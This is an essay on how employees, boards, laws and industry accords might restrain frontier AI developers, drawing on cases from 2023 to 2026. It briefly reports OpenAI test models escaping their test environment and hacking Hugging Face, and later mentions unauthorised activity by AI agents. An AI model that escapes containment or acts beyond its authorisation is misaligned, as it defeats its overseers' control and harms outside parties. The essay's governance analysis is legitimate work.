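The final count comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which also reported that the directors were at first ready to test whether staff would quit. Many might have stayed, but the test could have destroyed the company. The staff also influenced who replaced the directors. Their letter had named Bret Taylor as the kind of independent director OpenAI needed, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, and Taylor became the new board's chairman.

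### Why almost everyone signed

Loyalty to Altman explains some of the signatures. The three researchers who quit on Friday left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But two people with serious complaints about Altman also supported his return. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, changed sides after a weekend of pressure from staff. Murati tried to bring him back during her two days in charge, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

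Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer would have protected their jobs, and the software company Salesforce offered to match researchers' pay, but neither offer could protect the value of their OpenAI shares if the company collapsed. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead the following February.

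The directors' silence made their decision hard to defend. Even Shear, whom they had appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence against Altman. McCauley testified that the board heard at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees who heard this from the founders and almost nothing from the board could reasonably conclude that the board had a weak case.

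By Monday OpenAI was also in real danger of collapsing. Customers were contacting its rivals, the rivals were trying to recruit its researchers, and investors were considering legal action. An employee who thought the board was right about Altman might still have preferred his return to the company's collapse.

The petition was not a secret ballot, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of which motive mattered most. On Monday night only 23 people had not signed. Another signature would have made no difference by then, but a returning chief executive might notice who had refused. Loyalty and anger at the board probably explain the first few hundred signatures better than the last few hundred. Nearly all of the signers also had a financial reason to want the same result, though few may have signed for money alone.

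On any of these readings, the episode is a reason to doubt that employees will restrain executives, because the directors used their strongest power over a chief executive and the staff got their decision reversed.

### Protests that asked for restraint

The table puts protests that won a lasting or temporary concession first and those that achieved least last.

| Protest | Demand | Who took part | Result |
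|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Stop threatening the shares of leavers who refuse to promise silence | A few former employees | OpenAI dropped the threat |
| Google, 2018 | End work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage | Thousands signed and several resigned | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew the promise in 2025 |
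| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | More than 30 signers, including nine former employees | The nonprofit kept control, but the profit cap ended |
| Google and OpenAI, early 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 900 signers | OpenAI signed a contract and then amended it; Google signed one later |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Let staff warn about risks without retaliation | 13 signers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No developer adopted all of its principles |
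| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Drop military contracts | 200 signers, about 5% of staff | Google kept them |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 600 signers, later about 1,000 | Google signed the contract |

OpenAI gave in fastest over its exit agreements. It had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in the company's leaders, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* Within about a week of the news site Vox reporting the terms, OpenAI said it would not take earned shares from anyone and released most former staff from the promise. The terms threatened every employee's savings, so the company had little hope of keeping their support.

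The "Right to Warn" letter of the following month asked for more. Its signers wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers gave few details of what had gone wrong. Confidentiality agreements, which the letter was partly protesting, may have kept them from saying more. Lawmakers have since done more than the companies to act on the letter's proposals.

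Former OpenAI employees and other experts opposed the company's restructuring in a letter to the attorneys general, who could block the plan. The letter called the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). OpenAI conceded less than two weeks later. The letter was probably not decisive, because OpenAI was already negotiating with the attorneys general, but it gave them insiders' reasons to insist.

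### Google's military contracts in 2018 and 2026

Google's employees made similar demands in 2018 and 2026 but succeeded only the first time. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI developers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow the company's models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This was the firmest refusal by any developer, and it came from the chief executive rather than a staff revolt.

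Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter urging their companies to take the same position as Anthropic. About 450 people had signed when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared, and Fortune (2026) later counted nearly 900. OpenAI soon signed a contract with the military anyway. After staff and customers objected, Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI then added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, according to TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’*. Altman told staff that the company would still have no say in the military's operational decisions.

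Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google, reasoned that the company would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because a few stars do the work that is hardest to replace (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). He therefore tried to use the leverage of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the contract.

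Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body whose seven members the chief scientist would appoint. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. The company could override the body's advice but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to two senior policy officials. Turner never received an assessment, and Google signed the Pentagon's contract in late April without announcing it internally.

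Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief, together with the memory of the 2018 protest over Maven, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. But the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons is not binding, and Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign over it. Turner left, and so did Dean, in August, though Dean has not publicly given the contract as his reason.

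Since Maven, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment had shown Google what might happen if it refused. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google had also since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had made employees more worried about their jobs.

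The protest at Google also involved a smaller share of staff. Alphabet employs about 190,000 people, so the eventual 1,000 signatures came from roughly one employee in 190, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff signed their letter in 2023. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported that two-fifths of the first 560 signers worked in the AI division, and that more than 18 were senior staff.

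Some of Google DeepMind's London staff have turned to unions to seek an independent ethics body, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds and an end to the Israeli and American militaries' use of Google's AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In a May 2026 ballot open only to Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% of votes supported unionising. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. In November the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot covering about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

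Winning the union ballot might not give Google DeepMind's UK staff a say over military work. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. Google argues that it would have to bargain only over issues like hours and holiday. The two sides could argue for a long time over whether a right to refuse military work is a working condition. Staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model.

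Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over military work and published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause for existing staff. Her resignation may have achieved more than the petitions, though on a different subject. Like OpenAI in 2024, Google has been more willing to change its rules on what employees may say than to give up something it wants to do.

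### Staff and executives who agree about the danger

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest letter of the year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The letter, which included no requests to employers, appeared in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

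Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slower pace now. This made the letter easy for executives to support. The letter is good evidence that employees and executives share a fear about automated AI research, but it provides little evidence of whether employees would vote for a delay that their chief executive opposed.

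In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Employees at several companies then urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, set out to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

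The timing suggests that staff had some influence. However, Altman had already said in July that the industry might have to control its pace (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and his offer in September depended on what rivals did. Staff helped change what their leaders said in public, which is an achievement, but they had no way to make those leaders act on what they said.

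### Shares, share sales and votes

Until a company goes public, its employees can usually turn shares into cash only when it arranges a sale. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former employees who had held shares for at least two years sell to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. They sold about $6.6 billion of the $10.3 billion OpenAI had permitted. Anthropic's 2025 buyback, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, was more restrictive. Staff who had been there for two years could sell up to a fifth of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million each.

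These terms affect how freely employees can object. Shares that employees cannot yet sell tie their wealth to the company's next few years, while cash makes it easier to resign or annoy an executive. Had OpenAI's employees completed their sale in October 2023, they would have had less financial reason a month later to do whatever it took to save the company. But in 2025, OpenAI's staff kept more than a third of the shares they could have sold, presumably because many expected the price to rise.

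Wealth doesn't determine every employee's choices. Coxon left two months before his shares vested. Sutskever, who estimated his stake at about $7 billion according to ABC7 News, once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. Resignations like Coxon's are rare partly because the person who resigns bears the whole loss.

Voting for caution would usually cost an employee less than resigning in protest. Suppose an employee with $5 million in shares expects that delaying a model would lower the share price by 10%, a loss of $500,000. In a ballot of 5,000 people, one vote might have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, so voting for the delay would cost that employee only about $500 on average. Resigning just before a grant vests costs the entire grant. Employees who would never give up their shares in protest might therefore vote for caution, and the record of protests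 may understate how many would.

Because a single vote is unlikely to decide the result, employees also have little reason to vote carefully, and executives could warn them before the ballot that a delay would lower the share price. SAIC's employee shareholders had extra votes, and enough of them gave those up in the hope of a higher share price. OpenAI's staff had shares but no votes in 2023, and they defended the company's value by threatening to leave.

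Staff have opposed executives most readily when winning would hardly affect their own wealth. Alphabet's employees could object to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, without risking their savings, because one such contract makes little difference to the share price of so large a company. Most employees of AI developers now have shares but no votes. These cases suggest that giving them votes without large shareholdings would be safer, though there are too few cases to separate the effect of shares from that of votes with any confidence.

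### How long researchers will be hard to replace

In early 2025 Brookings predicted that researchers' power would only grow as AI became more capable. That looks doubtful now that AI writes much of the developers' code. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. For now they have leverage. DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years, and its managers worry about losing people.

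Automation raises the number of employees who must join a walkout for it to stop a developer's work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and needs at least 500 to keep working on its next model. A walkout by 501 stops the work. If AI systems take over enough tasks that 100 researchers can continue it, the walkout needs more than 900. OpenAI's staff were that united in 2023 when they defended their chief executive, but no known protest against the head of a frontier developer has had nearly as much support.

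Automation may concentrate researchers' leverage in the few people whom AI cannot yet replace before it removes that leverage altogether. Turner thought a handful of stars already had most of the leverage at Google. Those people tend to own the most shares and know the executives best, so they may be the least likely to confront them. The experience with Dean also shows that a campaign can depend heavily on one person's willingness to make a threat.

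Employees would not lose a legal right to vote just because AI could do their jobs. But a company that needs fewer employees has a smaller electorate and can decide whom to keep, so employees' votes would need protection against layoffs that executives time or target to change the result.

### Rules for an employee vote

The safest power to give employees is a vote that can only stop dangerous actions. The charter could list the decisions they can delay, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety test or weakening the company's safety policy. Employees could not use the vote to order a release or block a pause. They should also have no veto over the dismissal of a chief executive, because OpenAI's staff would surely have used one in 2023. Only the board could remove a reckless chief executive.

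The ballot should be secret, and someone outside the company should run it. Only about two-thirds of the first signers of Google's 2026 letter gave their names, which suggests that many employees fear the consequences of open dissent. A secret ballot also separates what employees think from what they threaten to do, which OpenAI's directors could not tell apart. Both sides should have to explain their positions in writing before the vote.

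Keeping large shareholders from dominating the vote is harder. One vote per person would help, and so would excluding anyone whose shares are worth more than, say, five years' salary. But Anthropic's staff hold so much in options that the limit might leave only recent hires eligible. Tying votes to charitable pledges, as Anthropic does with its Class E shares, has other problems. A developer could instead choose a panel of employees at random and pay its members a fixed sum for their shares while they serve. Senior researchers not on the panel could still give it evidence.

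Employees also need access to directors that executives cannot block. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure had relied on its leaders to keep the board informed, which did not work once the directors distrusted the chief executive. Safety staff could have a right to meet the independent directors alone, with a ban on retaliation and on lifelong promises of silence. Regular meetings might have changed what happened in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. The directors could have learned how many employees would leave with him, and staff could have asked someone other than him and Brockman why the board had done so.

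## Can one developer bind itself while its rivals do not?

A company can change its charter to give a staff ballot, a trust or a safety committee the power to stop its chief executive. Those who hold that power may still choose not to use it, because a rival would go ahead anyway and no charter can change what a rival does. People who argue about AI governance often treat granting the power and dealing with rivals as one problem.

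Suppose two developers are each about to release a risky model. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both release, 4% if only one does and 1% if neither does. If employees at one company block its release and the rival goes ahead, they lower the risk by one percentage point and their company loses a product launch. If their vote also stopped the rival, it would lower the risk by four points, and their company would still lose just the one launch. The same employees could reasonably allow the release if their vote bound only their own company but block it if the rival had to stop too.

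The example assumes that holding back alone helps at least a little. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that it might make things worse.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did. A 2024 revision kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

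Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes narrower promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
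| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a developer would lose the most by pausing.

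The threshold for a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into a single year, may not be far off. In November the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR used a different baseline, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

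Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

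Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no veto, and its appointees were a minority of the board at the time. It is unclear how individual directors voted or what the trustees advised, but the board had the formal power to stop the executives from ending the promise.

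Anthropic's argument has a serious weakness. Every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had become a burden. In the company's defence, withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it later under pressure. But the change confirms how little an internal policy can bind a company. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

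### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research institute, sees the change as proof that Anthropic's caution had always been partly marketing. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" and has long focused too little on the harm today's chatbots cause.

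The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Some signers want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down. The signers include Oliver Hart, co-author of the theory of amoral drift.

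"Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on its website the day it took effect. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety alleges the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. But The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back the safety law California passed in 2025.

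In October somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic asked for too little in this one. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out things the company wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing AI down were too new to put into legal language.

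Anthropic did not immediately respond to the November statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The closest thing to a reply came twelve days later in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful too. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's precautions far from adequate.

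Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at making the next generation more capable.

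This delay is the best evidence so far that a developer can slow down while its rivals do not. It also didn't scare investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay. Mynavi News reports that shares in other software companies fell because Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

But Anthropic's leaders chose the delay themselves, just after the company had raised a huge sum. Nobody outside the company could have required the delay or stopped Anthropic from cutting it short. It is evidence that executives sometimes restrain themselves, but it doesn't show that anyone else could restrain them if they chose not to.

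### Why owners give employees too little power

Competition is one reason a company might not give employees a say over its decisions. *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (1995), by the economists Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear, gives another that would apply even to a company with no rivals. It argues that some employee power makes a company more valuable, because employees tell managers about problems they would otherwise hide, and are more willing to make sacrifices in a crisis if they have seen the accounts. Too much power slows decisions down and does the company more harm than good. But employees' share of the gains keeps rising with their power, so a company might not give them a say even when doing so would make it more valuable.

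If *x* is the employees' power, *R*(*x*) the total gain and *s*(*x*) the employees' share of it, then:

owners' gain = (1 − *s*(*x*)) × *R*(*x*)

employees' gain = *s*(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Employees' power | Total gain | Employees' share | Employees' gain | Owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| A little | 115 | 20% | 23 | **92** |
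| Moderate | **120** | 30% | 36 | 84 |
| A lot | 115 | 40% | 46 | 69 |
| Very great | 100 | 50% | **50** | 50 |

The combined payoff to owners and employees is highest when employees have moderate power, but owners do best by granting only a little. If owners granted moderate power instead, they would lose 8 and employees would gain 13, a net gain of 5. Employees could in theory pay the owners 10 to accept the change, for instance through lower wages, leaving both better off. Owners might reasonably fear that employees would later use their new power to win the money back.

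Competition for capital makes this worse. A founder might accept 84, but investors could put their money into a rival that offered them 92. A law that required moderate employee power at every company would remove that alternative, at least within one country. The law would also have to set the limits of that power, because employees who chose the limits themselves would go much too far.

European studies have found that worker directors have small effects, so the real gain from more employee power may be much smaller than the table suggests. The model also counts only what owners and employees receive. The best level of employee power would be higher for society than for the company if employees made a catastrophe less likely, and lower if they mostly pressed for growth.

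### Laws on worker directors

Several existing or proposed rules would apply to every company of a certain kind.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | What it leaves to executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| German codetermination law | German companies with more than 500 employees (a third of the supervisory board) or more than 2,000 (half) | Courts, when employees, unions or shareholders ask | Daily management, and any strategy the shareholders' side supports |
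| Accountable Capitalism Act, a US bill from 2018 | Companies with revenue above $1 billion (at least 40% of directors) | A new federal office, which could revoke a company's charter | Anything a majority of the board supports |
| Reward Work Act, a US bill from 2018 | Companies listed on American exchanges (a third of directors) | The federal securities regulator | Anything a majority of the board supports |
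| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | California's attorney general; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Whether to train or release a model |
| State charity law | Charities, and through them companies they control, such as OpenAI | State attorneys general and courts | Any decision consistent with the charity's purpose |

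German law would not cover the American developers, because it applies to companies with a German legal form and generally counts only employees in Germany. If the United States copied its thresholds, Anthropic's 5,300 employees would elect half of the board. In German companies of that size, two of the six worker seats go to union nominees, a rule that would be awkward to copy in an industry with hardly any unions.

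Two American bills would have let employees elect some company directors, but neither became law. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would cover all five leading developers or their parent companies. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would not cover OpenAI while it stayed private. At Google, all of Alphabet's employees would vote, though most of them do not work on frontier AI. At SpaceX, the directors elected by workers would join a board that cannot dismiss Elon Musk.

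Worker directors could also displace directors chosen to protect a company's mission. On Anthropic's seven-member board, a 40% share for workers would round up to three seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could then keep its majority only by filling the other four, leaving none for shareholders. Congress would have to decide, with little evidence, whether employees or trustees better protect the public.

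More basically, these laws would make every company adopt the same structure without making any of them more cautious. They would solve the problem Freeman and Lazear describe, since no company could attract investors by giving its employees less power. But an employee director at OpenAI would still know that Anthropic might release a similar model next month, and might also own OpenAI shares and want it to beat its rivals. German worker directors seldom have fortunes in company stock, so their record is little reassurance about how directors who do would act.

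### Whistleblowers and attorneys general

SB 53 gives employees legal protection rather than votes. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and show the reports to their directors and officers every quarter.

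The protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its special protections do not cover contractors, researchers whose jobs don't involve safety, or anyone who goes to the press. A different California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or regulatory violation, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

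Anthropic's own policy goes further than SB 53 in some ways. The company promises to show its full risk reports to most of its staff, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. But Anthropic can rewrite this policy on its own, without the legislation needed to change SB 53.

Other whistleblower laws fill some of the gaps. Since August 2026, European Union rules have protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, including contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances people who go public. Anthropic's listing brought its staff under an American law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That law could protect someone who reported that the company had misled investors about safety. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI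 workers nationwide, including contractors.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could abandon a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking this law. SB 53 may discourage ambitious promises, since a company risks a fine only for breaking promises it has made. Anthropic addresses its duties under SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

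The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every half hour in early 2026. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. For companies this large, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

Attorneys general had much more leverage over OpenAI, but only because a charity controlled the company. They can sue any developer that deceives consumers, but they have no comparable power to set conditions for how Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX chooses its directors.

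The law Amodei now asks for would take more control away from executives. According to Mynavi News, he wants the authorities to be able to block the training or release of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. He would also make companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could be stricter in many areas. Unlike a law on worker directors, these rules would directly limit what a rival could do.

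### Agreements among developers

Developers could also promise one another to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for suspending frontier development on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) describes this condition as widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. OpenAI later said it had discussed pausing with companies including Anthropic and Google, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

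American antitrust law makes it risky for rival developers to agree to hold back a product, because they can look like a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support.

The government has so far supported something much weaker. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control:

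1. internal controls on what models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, and it is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The board committee could be useful, but at Meta and SpaceX the founder decides who sits on the board.

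### Moving away and foreign rivals

A company that dislikes a rule can try to escape it. In Germany, a firm just below the size at which it would need more worker representation can become a European Company, a legal form that often lets it keep its existing level as it grows. American companies can change their state of incorporation. Musk moved the incorporation of both Tesla and SpaceX to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package.

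Rules that apply to anyone who sells in a market or lists on its stock exchange are harder to avoid than rules that depend on where a company is incorporated. A developer could leave Delaware by filing paperwork, but it could not easily give up American customers or move its data centres. Even so, a federal law would be safer than a state law.

No American law binds developers in China. In a Boston 25 News article, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps asks whether American companies will rethink their guardrails as they face more competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

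How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. If developers produced two new generations a year and waited 60 to 90 days for each, they could lose four to six months a year, and the whole lead within one to three years. The real loss should be smaller, because other work could continue during the wait. American developers can therefore delay somewhat without China's agreement and still stay ahead, but probably not indefinitely.

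### What one developer can do alone

In October 2026, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, looked for steps that a company could take without waiting for its rivals. They start from the premise that each company can slow itself but none can slow the others. They therefore ask a developer only to publish:

- who can stop a training run or a release, and who can override that person;
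- a record of important decisions, with the name of whoever made each one and whether anyone challenged it beforehand;
- how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it;
- which checks must be complete before the next step.

This would reveal little about the technology to competitors and would not require a developer to slow down. It could still help employees and directors, who would know whom to ask and could point to a broken rule. The two times would also show whether checking was falling behind. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until July.

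Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication alone would not stop a determined executive. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. As a next step, the four propose a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to halt certain actions. A fund that all the developers pay into would cover the salary of the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic have access similar to an employee's, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that no developer has said who outside the company could stop anything.

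A developer's customers and investors could also act alone. Hospitals and banks could refuse to buy from a developer that would not say who can stop a release, and governments could require an answer in their contracts. Investors could refuse to hold its shares. Selling would be a stronger protest than voting at Anthropic, where shareholders have almost no say.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the power to halt training and releases take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. A developer could then sign early without putting itself at a disadvantage. Choosing the number is difficult. If all five leading developers had to sign, any one of them could block the agreement by refusing, but if four were enough, the fifth could stay out and continue at full speed while the others waited.
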